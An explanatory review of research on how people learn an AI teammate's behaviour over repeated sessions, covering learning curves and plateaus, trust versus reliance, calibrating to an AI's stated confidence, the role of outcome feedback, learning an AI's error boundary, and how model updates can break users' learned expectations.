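# How people learn an AI teammate over repeated sessions

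## What people learn about an AI partner and how learning is measured

A person who works with the same AI system repeatedly forms beliefs about what it will do next, what it does well, and where it goes wrong. Psychologists call this set of beliefs a mental model. Researchers who study human-AI teams want to know how much experience it takes before a mental model stops changing, whether it is correct by then, and how much of it lasts from one day to the next.

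Suppose Ruth plays a two-player cooking game with an AI partner. In the first game she cannot tell whether the partner will fetch the onions or leave them to her, and the two get in each other's way. By the tenth game she knows that it always goes to the nearer stove, so she takes the farther one. By the hundredth she has stopped watching it. She may have learned where the partner is dependable, or she may only have grown used to it. Her behaviour looks the same either way until the partner does something unexpected.

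"A hundred times" is also imprecise, because it could refer to trials, episodes or sessions. A trial is one decision about the AI, such as accepting or rejecting a piece of advice. An episode is one complete round of a shared task, here one game, and can contain dozens of trials. A session is one sitting, with hours or days before the next. If Ruth plays five games an evening, she plays her hundredth game in her twentieth session. By then she has had nineteen breaks in which to forget, while someone who makes a hundred decisions in one sitting has had no breaks. Experiments also differ in whether they give outcome feedback, which means telling the person after a decision whether the AI was right. A cooking game gives only partial outcome feedback, since a late order does not show whose mistake delayed it.

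### Accuracy, reliance, trust and confidence

Four quantities can change as Ruth gains experience, and they need not change together.

- Accuracy is how often she correctly predicts what the AI will do, or whether it will succeed. To predict well she has to know its error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong, and its edge cases, the unusual situations that it cannot handle properly.
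- Reliance is what she does with the AI: whether she accepts its output, delegates to it or leaves it unchecked.
- Trust is the attitude to the AI that she reports, usually on a questionnaire.
- Own confidence is how sure she is that her beliefs about the AI are right. Stated confidence is something else, the probability of being right that an AI reports with its answer. Calibration is the agreement between a level of confidence and the actual rate of being right, so a well-calibrated Ruth who feels 90% sure of her predictions gets nine in ten of them right.

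Trust and reliance are the two concepts that people most often confuse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and distinguished trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They also distinguished both from appropriate reliance, which means taking the advice when it is correct and refusing it when it is wrong. A person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will usually do well, but without showing that they can tell its good advice from its bad. People may also rely on AI without fully trusting it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied on AI answers even though they doubted their accuracy, partly because no human expert was available at two in the morning.

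People's confidence in their understanding of a system can likewise fail to match their accuracy. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, built a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then had 200 people predict the output of a program that labels the sentiment of texts. When the researchers made the program more random, people's predictions got worse, but the program felt no less predictable to them. Adding explanations changed how predictable the program felt but did not make predictions more accurate. People who scored higher on the questionnaire did predict somewhat better, whereas people who reported more trust predicted worse. High self-ratings are therefore hard to interpret on their own. In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*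 (2026), 73% believed that they fully understood how their AI agent behaves, and fewer than 1% reported no understanding. These figures measure confidence and don't show how often the same people could predict the agent's next action. Owners of new cars can also grow more confident over months that they understand a driver-assistance system without understanding it any better.

The quantities can also change at different speeds. Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Out of sync*, put an AI teammate into the group chats of 17 student teams, in weekly sessions of about ten minutes. One version of the teammate challenged quick agreement, and a more supportive version drew in quiet members. Students adjusted their language to the teammate's role in the first session. Their ratings of its helpfulness changed from session to session, depending on what it had just done. Their view of how well the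 team worked together took the whole five weeks to change. Teams with the supportive version began below the others on this measure and ended above them, even though students rated that version less helpful throughout. A study that stopped after one week would therefore have ranked the two versions in the opposite order on collaboration. The collaboration measure used only three questions, with modest internal consistency, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

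### Two curves, two answers

A learning curve plots a measure of understanding or behaviour against the amount of experience. A plateau is the stretch of the curve where further experience brings no measurable change, at whatever level of accuracy. Let P(n) be the measure at trial n, P1 the starting level and Pmax the plateau. Psychologists mostly use two formulas. The exponential curve is

P(n) = Pmax − (Pmax − P1) · e^(−k(n−1))

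and the power law is

P(n) = Pmax − (Pmax − P1) · n^(−b)

In both equations, Pmax − P1 is the total possible gain, and the last factor is the fraction of that gain that remains. The constants k and b set the speed of learning. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, explain the difference between the curves using the relative learning rate, which is the current rate of improvement divided by the improvement that remains possible. For the exponential curve, this rate is constant. With k = 0.06, every trial closes about 6% of the remaining gap. For the power law, the rate is b/n, which shrinks with experience. With b = 0.5, it falls to 1% by trial 50.

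Suppose Ruth predicts her partner's next move correctly 50% of the time at first and eventually levels off at 90%. She has made 90% of this 40-point gain when she reaches 86%. On the exponential curve, this happens when e^(−0.06(n−1)) = 0.1, so n = 1 + ln(10)/0.06, or about trial 39. On the power law, it happens when n^(−0.5) = 0.1, at trial 100.

| Share of the gain made | Exponential, k = 0.06 | Power law, b = 0.5 |
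|---|---|---|
| 50% | trial 13 | trial 4 |
| 90% | trial 39 | trial 100 |
| 95% | trial 51 | trial 400 |
| 99% | trial 78 | trial 10,000 |

The power-law learner is ahead until about trial 29 and behind after that. When learning stabilizes therefore depends on which curve and threshold the researcher chooses. The choice matters most in short experiments, because the researcher then uses the formula to guess the results of trials that nobody ran.

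Some people improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, a pattern that suits the learning of a partner. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues add a delay parameter τ to the exponential curve, so that the share of the gain still to come is (τ + 1)/(τ + e^(k(n−1))). With τ = 0 this is the ordinary exponential. With τ = 5 and the same k of 0.06, Ruth reaches 90% of her gain at about trial 68 instead of 39. The delayed exponential fit best for most of the tasks they examined, which were tasks such as mental arithmetic and memory search, measured by speed of response. Applying the same law to beliefs about an AI is an assumption, though a reasonable one to start from.

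### What averages hide

For decades psychologists favoured the power law over the exponential because it fitted their averaged data better. Evans and colleagues recount that this preference reversed once researchers fitted each person separately, because averaging exponential curves can produce a curve that resembles a power law. For example, an exponential learner with k = 0.2 makes 90% of the gain by about trial 13, and one with k = 0.02 does so by trial 116. Their average reaches 90% around trial 81, which matches neither learner. The average rises steeply while both are learning, then slowly when only the second has anything left to learn, much as a power law does.

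The review *Slow or sudden* traces the complaint about group averages to animal research of the 1930s, when the psychologist Krechevsky insisted that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying the individual. Averages distort learning most when people learn all at once. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect answers, but at different moments. The group average rose gradually, although no simulated learner had improved that way. Smith and Ell then studied real people learning a rule for sorting striped patterns, and aligned their records at the point where each person reached 83% correct. Accuracy rose there by about 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next. Aligning records this way can exaggerate a jump, so they ran further simulations to check and found almost no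 exaggeration.

Some people learn gradually, some suddenly, and some not at all. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 records of people playing online brain-training games, each 500 rounds long. The averages fitted a single smooth power law almost perfectly, but most individual records fitted better as two or three curves joined end to end, as if the player had changed strategy. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection*, a single smooth curve was the best description for only 14% to 22% of players, depending on the game. The joined curves fitted only slightly better, though, accounting for 91% of the variation in learning, against 86% for a single power law. *Behavioral Repertoire Influences the Rate and Nature of Learning in Climbing* shows individual curves for eight climbers, of whom four improved gradually,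 two or three suddenly, and one never.

The same problem occurs with beliefs about AI. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with AI help, ten in each of three kinds of task. After every decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers compared each change of estimate with a Bayesian benchmark, the change that a consistent reasoner would make. If such a reasoner starts at 70%, gives that belief the weight of ten observations and then sees the AI fail three times, the estimate should drop to 7/13, or about 54%. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark, but people were not uniformly cautious, since 67% of the reports did not move at all and those that did moved nearly the full distance.

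Biswas and colleagues point out that people whose reports stay the same may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to enter it on the scale. But the people whose reports never changed in 30 trials also ended with less accurate estimates, off by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with 21.1 for everyone else, even though the feedback they saw was just as surprising. Some people also fail to learn when to believe an AI's stated confidence, even after fifty trials with feedback.

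### A plateau can be wrong

A flat curve shows only that a belief has stopped changing. For example, in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and, after each set, estimate how many questions another player had got right. The other player was an AI for half of the workers and a person for the other half. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the true score.

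With this feedback, estimates shifted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly afterwards. They were still inaccurate after all 16 sets, when workers rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 points out of 12 above human players chosen to be equally good. The errors were clearer on individual topics. Workers noticed that an AI was better at some subjects than others, but they kept their estimates too close to its overall average, so they underrated it on its strong subjects and overrated it on its weak ones. People need to know an AI's strengths and weaknesses by topic to decide when to step in.

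A plateau may also be temporary. In Donner and Hardy's multi-part records, the first part typically lasted about 125 rounds, spread over two to three months, before the player shifted to something new. At most of these shifts, performance dropped for a while and then rose above its old level. If a study ends during a plateau, researchers cannot tell whether the person has finished learning.

### Scoring what survives a break

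Retention is how much of what a person learned in one session they still know at the start of the next. The simplest score compares the first result of a session with the last result of the previous one. If Ruth starts at 50% correct, ends Monday at 80% and starts Thursday at 71%, she has lost nine points and kept 21 of the 30 she gained, or 70%.

Each prediction is either right or wrong, so researchers have to pool several trials on each side of the comparison, and small pools are noisy. For someone whose true accuracy is 80%, accuracy measured over ten predictions has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which is more than Ruth's loss. Larger pools reduce the noise but include trials on which she is already relearning. The score therefore means little unless researchers test many people.

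Smoothing a learning curve can erase a loss between sessions. Researchers often smooth by averaging over a window that slides from trial to trial. If sessions fall on Monday and Thursday, an 11-trial window centred on Thursday's first trial includes five trials from Monday. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016) studied gerbils that learned over three sessions to avoid a mild shock. They recommend estimating each session separately, because a window that spans the break blurs any abrupt change there. Performance can rise or fall across a break, and the change varies between groups of people. In *A Golden Age for Motor Skill Learning?*, ten-year-olds threw darts worse at the start of a second day and then recovered, while the curves of 18-year-olds and older adults levelled off over the same break.

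### Why the evidence comes from outside games

Few studies have followed many people playing with the same AI teammate for weeks, which would be the ideal evidence. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, and can list only a few that follow trust or reliance for longer. Nixon and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies of people learning with AI that found the same shortage. Evidence covering more than a day or two therefore has to come partly from studies of AI advisers, driver assistance and coding tools.

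Users of these systems must also learn from experience when to leave the machine alone, but the rest of what they learn differs from what people learn about a game-playing teammate. In a typical experiment, an adviser offers an answer and waits, and its next answer doesn't depend on whether the person accepts. This design makes the error boundary easy to study but leaves out coordination. Ruth's cooking partner acts at the same time as she does, and its next move may depend on hers, so she also learns how it responds to her. If the partner adapts too, its behavior changes while she is learning about it.

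Adaptive cruise control is even further from an AI teammate. It holds the speed the driver sets and slows down to keep a gap from the car ahead. Because it follows fixed rules and does not adapt to its user, driving studies cannot show how long two partners take to adjust to each other. They can still show how beliefs about a stable system form and fade over weeks, including beliefs about edge cases that a driver may not meet for months.

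## Fifty trials with feedback: learning when to believe an AI's stated confidence

The confidence scores that AI systems report are often inaccurate, and neural networks and language models tend to be overconfident. People can still use the scores if they learn what they mean for a particular AI, for example that it is right only half the time when it reports 75% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured how well people learn this over 50 trials with outcome feedback.

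The 200 participants worked online in a single sitting, with a median length of about nine minutes. On each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second. The screen then showed which colour the AI judged most numerous and its confidence, to the nearest 10%. The participant judged whether the AI was correct, saw the result at once, and earned one cent for a correct judgement. There were equal numbers of dots in each colour, so participants couldn't check the AI's answer by looking. They could beat chance only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

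The AI was right half the time in every condition, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 50%. The four conditions differed in how much confidence the AI stated when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Condition | AI's typical confidence when right | AI's typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
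| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved in all four conditions. With the overconfident AI, they started close to chance because they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. With the reversed AI, they started below chance, since anyone who believed its confidence scores would usually judge wrongly.

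Even someone who knew the pattern exactly could reach at most 97% accuracy, because right and wrong answers occasionally came with the same score. In the reversed condition, participants closed about half of the gap between their early accuracy and 97%. In the other three conditions, they closed between 69% and 76% of it.

Fifty trials were enough to show that people can learn to read confidence scores, but not whether they had finished learning or how many trials they need. Li and Steyvers showed that accuracy rose with trial number, but their regression assumes a steady rise in log-odds, a scale explained below, so it cannot detect a plateau. The early and late averages are compatible with very different learning curves. Assuming exponential learning in the standard condition, people would have made 90% of their gain by about trial 85 if their accuracy was heading for 97%, or by about trial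 41 if it was heading for 88%.

### How one outcome changes a belief

To explain the improvement, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which two numbers describe what a participant believes about the AI. The model uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. Let c be the AI's stated confidence, and let v be the participant's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Then

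ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which determines how far the participant believes the AI when it reports 50% confidence. The slope w is sensitivity, or how much the participant's estimate changes with the AI's score. A participant with b = 0 and w = 1 believes every score exactly as reported. If w is negative, the participant thinks higher confidence means lower accuracy.

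After each trial the participant sees the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference between the outcome and the estimate, g − v, is the prediction error. It changes both numbers:

new b = b + α_b · (g − v)

new w = w + α_w · (g − v) · ln(c/(1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how strongly an error changes each number. Psychologists call this way of updating the Rescorla–Wagner rule and first used it to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. Here, each person has separate learning rates for trials where the AI was right and trials where it was wrong.

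Suppose Ruth is in the overconfident condition and has b = 0.62 and w = 0.6, about where the average participant began. The AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong.

1. Before she saw the outcome, her log-odds were 0.62 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.94, so her estimate v was about 0.87.
2. Her prediction error is 0 − 0.87 = −0.87.
3. After a wrong answer, the average learning rates in this condition were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Her b falls by 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.40, to 0.22. Her w falls by 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.2 = 0.10, to 0.50.
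4. The next time the AI reports 90%, her log-odds are 0.22 + 0.50 × 2.2 = 1.32, and her estimate is about 0.79.

The same mistake changes how Ruth reads other scores. Her estimate for an answer at 50% confidence drops from 65% to 55%, although she has seen no new answer at that level. If the AI had been right at 90%, her estimate for that score would have risen only from 87% to 91%, because she already expected it to be right. A few confident mistakes can therefore cause a lasting loss of trust. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), five miscalibrated answers were enough to reduce people's trust, which stayed lower in later interactions.

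Over the 50 trials, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to almost 3 in every condition except the reversed one. Baseline trust and sensitivity together determine the score at which a participant thinks the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. For Ruth, this score is 26% at the start, and the overconfident AI almost never reported less than that, even when it was wrong. With the overconfident condition's average values at trial 50, the score is about 66%, fairly close to the best cut-off of 75%.

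Participants still gave the scores too little weight. On the log-odds scale, the scores for right and wrong answers averaged 2 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bayes' rule gives w = 2/0.5² = 8 for a reasoner who knew this, nearly three times the value participants reached. For example, when the standard AI reported 60%, it was right about 96% of the time, but the average participant's estimate for that score rose only from about 70% at the start to 80% by trial 50. Inattention may explain some of this shortfall, because the model has no separate term for careless answers.

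Li and Steyvers also found that people learned at different rates from right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after wrong answers (0.46) than after right ones (0.29). With the underconfident AI, it changed faster after right answers (0.51) than after wrong ones (0.14). They conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal the AI's bias. With the overconfident AI, the learning rates for sensitivity differed even more (0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones), but they are harder to interpret because most of that AI's wrong answers came with scores near 50%. At those scores, the log-odds are close to zero, so the formula barely changes w at any learning rate.

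The model predicted 75% of individual judgements. It assumes that every outcome changes a person's beliefs at least slightly, but most of the belief reports that Biswas and colleagues analysed did not change after an outcome. In their data, the size of the gap between the outcome and the person's expectation predicted whether the report changed. The assumption and the data could both be right if people changed their beliefs slightly without reporting it.

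### When higher confidence means lower accuracy

Participants differed much more from one another in the reversed condition. Li and Steyvers counted people as learners if they judged more than 60% of trials 31 to 50 correctly. By this measure, 44% of participants in the reversed condition did not learn, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. The measure is rough, since about 13% of people who guessed on all 20 trials would count as learners.

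Learners and non-learners both began by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. By trial 50, the learners' average sensitivity was −2.15, so they had come to expect the opposite. The non-learners' average was 0.01, so the scores had almost no effect on their judgements. They had apparently stopped believing the scores without noticing that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The average for the whole condition, −1.2, does not represent either group.

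Some of the non-learners may have been pressing buttons at random, which would also produce a sensitivity near zero. But random assignment should have spread such people evenly across the conditions, so they can account for only about a third of the non-learners here. Most of the rest probably found the reversed scale too hard to learn in 50 trials.

In the model, outcomes changed learners' sensitivity more than non-learners'. When the AI was right, the learning rate was 0.14 for learners and 0.04 for non-learners. When it was wrong, the rates were 0.50 and 0.015, a more than thirtyfold difference. The two groups had similar learning rates for baseline trust. These figures describe the difference between the groups but don't explain it, because the researchers estimated them from the same judgements they used to sort people into learners and non-learners.

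People may learn more slowly outside this experiment. Li and Steyvers point out that participants received feedback immediately after every judgement and had no chance to form their own opinion, whereas people at work can often check an answer themselves. The experiment also lasted only one session, so it cannot show how much participants would have remembered a few days later. The researchers also made the confidence scores unusually informative by keeping those for right and wrong answers far apart. If an AI gives less informative scores, or none, users have to work out from the task itself where it fails.

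### Reliance without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared people who received outcome feedback with people who did not. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers instructed the assistant, a language model from OpenAI, to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. Some experiments also had a mixed assistant, which was right half the time.

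In the fifth conversation the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

| Final question | Feedback after each conversation | After a helpful assistant | After an unhelpful assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure of the answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure of the answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
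| Participant was confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had misled them four times. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The results for unsure participants come from two experiments run at different times, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The results for confident participants are stronger evidence because they come from a single experiment that randomly assigned people to feedback.

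In the two experiments that ended with a question participants were unsure about, reliance changed systematically over the first four conversations only when people received feedback. With feedback, people who disagreed with the unhelpful assistant adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth, while reliance on the helpful assistant rose from 80% to 95%. Results were less clear in the experiment with random assignment, where reliance on the helpful assistant rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations even without feedback. But the 100% comes from only 18 conversations, and reliance dropped to 38% on the final question.

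Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. When a question has two options, an assistant that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the user can choose the other answer. This is the same problem as the reversed confidence scale, and four conversations were not enough for most people to solve it. On the final question, 61% of unsure participants still adopted the unhelpful assistant's answer. Trust had fallen further than reliance. When asked how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, people who had used it averaged only 2.5 out of 7.

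People without feedback noticed some errors. In the experiment with random assignment, those who disagreed with the assistant during the first four conversations adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was true and 48% of the time when it was false. But rejecting false answers did not make them more wary of the assistant on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant is unreliable. Feedback removes this uncertainty, and it also worked when participants saw only a one-line recommendation instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% adopted the final answer of a helpful source and 6% adopted that of an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

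People relied heavily on AI from the start. In another experiment, by Jones and colleagues, all participants received feedback and discussed the questions with either an AI or another person, who might be helpful or mixed. In the first conversation, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. About four in five of those first AI answers were true, and no assistant in this experiment was consistently wrong, so the 83% does not measure reliance on one that is. After four conversations, reliance was 90% for the helpful AI, not a statistically significant increase, and 55% for the mixed one. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI assistants and mostly lose it when they see errors. Li and Steyvers likewise estimated that their participants began by trusting the AI too much. A good record may still increase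 reliance a little. When Jones and colleagues compared only conversations in which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong, reliance rose from 74% at first to 90% after a helpful record.

Five conversations are few, and the researchers did not pay participants for accuracy, so people might learn without feedback if they had more time or more reason to try. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 participants each completed 160 trials and could earn a bonus for accurate answers. On each trial they looked at a photograph of a face, estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. They never learned the person's true age.

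The researchers found no clear evidence that participants became more accurate or used the recommendations differently over the trials, although the test for a trend in accuracy after advice came close to significance (p = 0.057). On average, participants' estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 62% of the faces before they saw the recommendation and 66% afterwards. The AI was right about 76% of the faces, and copying its answers would have been more accurate than 91% of participants. At the end, participants guessed that the AI had been right 67% of the time, and those told the true figure at the start guessed 68%.

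People relied on the AI too little in this experiment and too much in the conversations, and both errors persisted without feedback. The comparison with Li and Steyvers is not exact, because the age-guessing AI gave no confidence scores and there was less to learn about when to believe it. Still, 160 trials without feedback produced no clear improvement, while 50 trials with feedback raised accuracy by 24 points or more. The prediction-error model accounts for this difference. If a person never sees the outcome g, there is no prediction error to change b or w, and the learning curve is flat from the first trial. A researcher might mistake this flat curve for a plateau, but it shows only what the person believed at the start.

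*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together. Only ten gave outcome feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial. The typical study had one session of 30 trials.

Berger and colleagues also compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do slightly worse in studies without feedback, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better in studies with it, by 0.12, but the difference between the two groups of studies was uncertain. The difference was clearer when the AI also explained its answers, with the combination doing 0.31 standard deviations worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. An explanation shows what the AI relied on,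 and feedback lets the user learn when that is a sign that the answer is right. But none of the 74 studies assigned people to feedback or no feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

### When feedback is late or ambiguous

Outside these experiments, feedback often arrives late and does not show which piece of advice was wrong. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval strategy game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, making a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for attack, and another how many to use for defence. Players could see a running score during the game but learned the final result only at the end.

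Players changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but they often missed the decisions that had caused the bad result and changed something else. They also tended to blame one of the two advisers, but not reliably the one whose advice needed correcting. The study had only 26 players. Each played six games, and the advisers were well trained in some games and poorly trained in others, so players had little time to learn a stable pattern.

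A full game could contain fourteen recommendations, seven from each adviser, and players had to use the final score as feedback on all of them. In Li and Steyvers' task, fourteen recommendations would have produced fourteen separate prediction errors, each tied to a known confidence score. People may therefore have had far less chance to learn about an AI than the number of games they have played with it suggests.

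## Learning where an AI fails, and relearning after an update

A doctor whose AI program reports no confidence scores may still notice a pattern in its mistakes, such as poor results with elderly patients. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how people learn such patterns, using a game called CAJA in which the only thing worth learning is the AI's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

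### The assembly-line game

In CAJA, the player watches objects such as small red circles and large blue squares pass along an assembly line. On each trial, an AI named Marvin labels one object as defective or not defective. The player either accepts the label or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the correct label, and then sees what she has earned. CAJA assigns the true labels at random, so players can learn which objects Marvin gets wrong but not how to judge the objects themselves.

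Accepting a right label earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents. Pressing "compute" earns nothing and costs nothing. If Ruth thinks that Marvin has a probability p of being right about an object, accepting its label is worth on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only if p is above 0.8, so she should accept only when she is more than 80% sure that Marvin is right. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports that players knew the payoffs and that Marvin was right 80% of the time. At that accuracy, always accepting earns nothing on average, the same as always computing. A player who knew the error boundary exactly would accept four labels in five and earn 3.2 cents per trial, or $3.20 over 100 trials.

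Bansal and colleagues hired 25 online workers for each condition and discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, to exclude people who were not trying. This probably also excluded some who tried and never found the pattern, so the results may make learning look more complete than it was.

The researchers compared the workers' earnings on each trial with those of a player who knew the error boundary. The gap shrank as the game went on, and Bansal reports that it fell to zero for most workers. Early in the game, the gap was widest on trials where Marvin was wrong, because workers did not yet know which labels to reject.

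Bansal and colleagues also followed one worker's decisions in detail. In her game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles and right about everything else.

1. She accepted a wrong label for a small red circle, and learned to refuse labels for small red circles.
2. She then started refusing labels for red circles of any size, although Marvin was right about the large ones.
3. Small blue circles caught her out several times before she learned to refuse those labels too.
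4. She made one more mistake on a small red circle. After that, she refused the labels for all small circles and accepted the rest.

She made most of her mistakes before trial 45, by which time an AI with 80% accuracy has made about nine errors. Her belief about Marvin was too narrow when it covered only small red circles. When it covered all red circles, it was too broad in one way and still too narrow in another. A group average would hide these changes in her belief.

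Some workers also described the cases where they thought Marvin was wrong. The researchers graded these descriptions without looking at the scores. Workers whose descriptions were correct had earned the most, those who were partly correct had earned less, and those who were wrong or unsure had earned the least. The scores therefore seem a reasonable measure of how well people understood the error boundary.

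### Which error boundaries people can learn

"Marvin is wrong about small circles" is a rule with two conditions, one for size and one for shape. Bansal and colleagues varied how many conditions the rule had, from two to six, and how many properties the player could see, from two to seven. In some games Marvin had two separate rules, so it was wrong about both red squares and small circles.

Workers earned less when there were two rules, and generally less when the objects had more visible properties. Both add possibilities to rule out. If every property has two values, such as red and blue, then three properties allow 12 different rules with two conditions, and seven properties allow 84. A worker looking for two such rules among seven properties has almost 3,500 pairs to choose from.

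Adding conditions to a single rule instead raised workers' earnings when the number of visible properties stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors became more specific. With three properties, there are eight kinds of object. A rule with two conditions covers two of them, while a rule with three conditions covers only one, which the worker can memorize. The number of separate rules therefore seems a better guide to difficulty than the number of conditions.

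These comparisons use the last 50 of 100 trials, in which a perfect player would earn about $1.60. No group averaged more than $1.50.

The researchers also made the errors partly random. The table shows the four versions they tested, with three visible properties and a two-condition rule. The average gains follow from the payoffs.

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the rule | Marvin's error rate on other objects | Average gain from accepting, objects that fit | Average gain from accepting, other objects | Workers choosing the better action over 100 trials |
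|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Trend rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Trend rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Trend rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Randomness made learning harder even when Marvin was wrong only about objects that fit the rule. When its error rate on those objects was 70%, there were several trials where Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since Marvin was right about those objects only 30% of the time.

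When Marvin could be wrong about any object, workers barely improved in 100 trials. The payoffs help to explain why. On objects outside the rule, Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the 80% threshold for accepting. A worker who had seen 80 such objects could estimate this accuracy only with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so she could hardly tell whether accepting was worthwhile. Refusing also lost her only one cent per object on average. But low stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because scores in this version fell furthest below the best possible score.

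An AI's errors can look random to its user even when they have a definite cause. Bansal and colleagues point out that a program may use information the user cannot see, so two cases look identical to her but the program is right about only one. Current systems may often be hard to learn for this reason. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes generative AI as superhuman at some tasks and brittle at others, with failures that are often opaque.

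Few researchers have followed up these experiments. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work compares different patterns of AI error, and *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) notes that studies have typically treated people as static recipients of advice. The evidence on the effects of complexity and randomness therefore comes largely from one artificial game, with about 19 workers left in each condition.

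### When a better AI makes new mistakes

Developers regularly replace an AI system with a more accurate one, which may be wrong about cases that the old one got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The program is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it with elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes with elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps trusting it with them.

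Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if it introduces no errors where she has learned to trust the AI. More exactly, the new version must be right in every case where she trusted the old version and it was right. A developer with thousands of users cannot check what each of them believes, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that needs no information about users:

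C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

The score is 1 if the update introduces no new errors, and 0 if the new version gets everything wrong that the old one got right. Suppose the doctor's program handles 1,000 patients. The old version gets 950 of them right. The new version gets 20 wrong, all of them elderly patients whom the old version got right. The score is then 930/950, or about 98%. But if only 100 of the 1,000 patients are elderly, the program's accuracy with them is now 80%. An update can therefore score high and still cause a serious problem for a user who relies on the AI in the area where the new errors fall.

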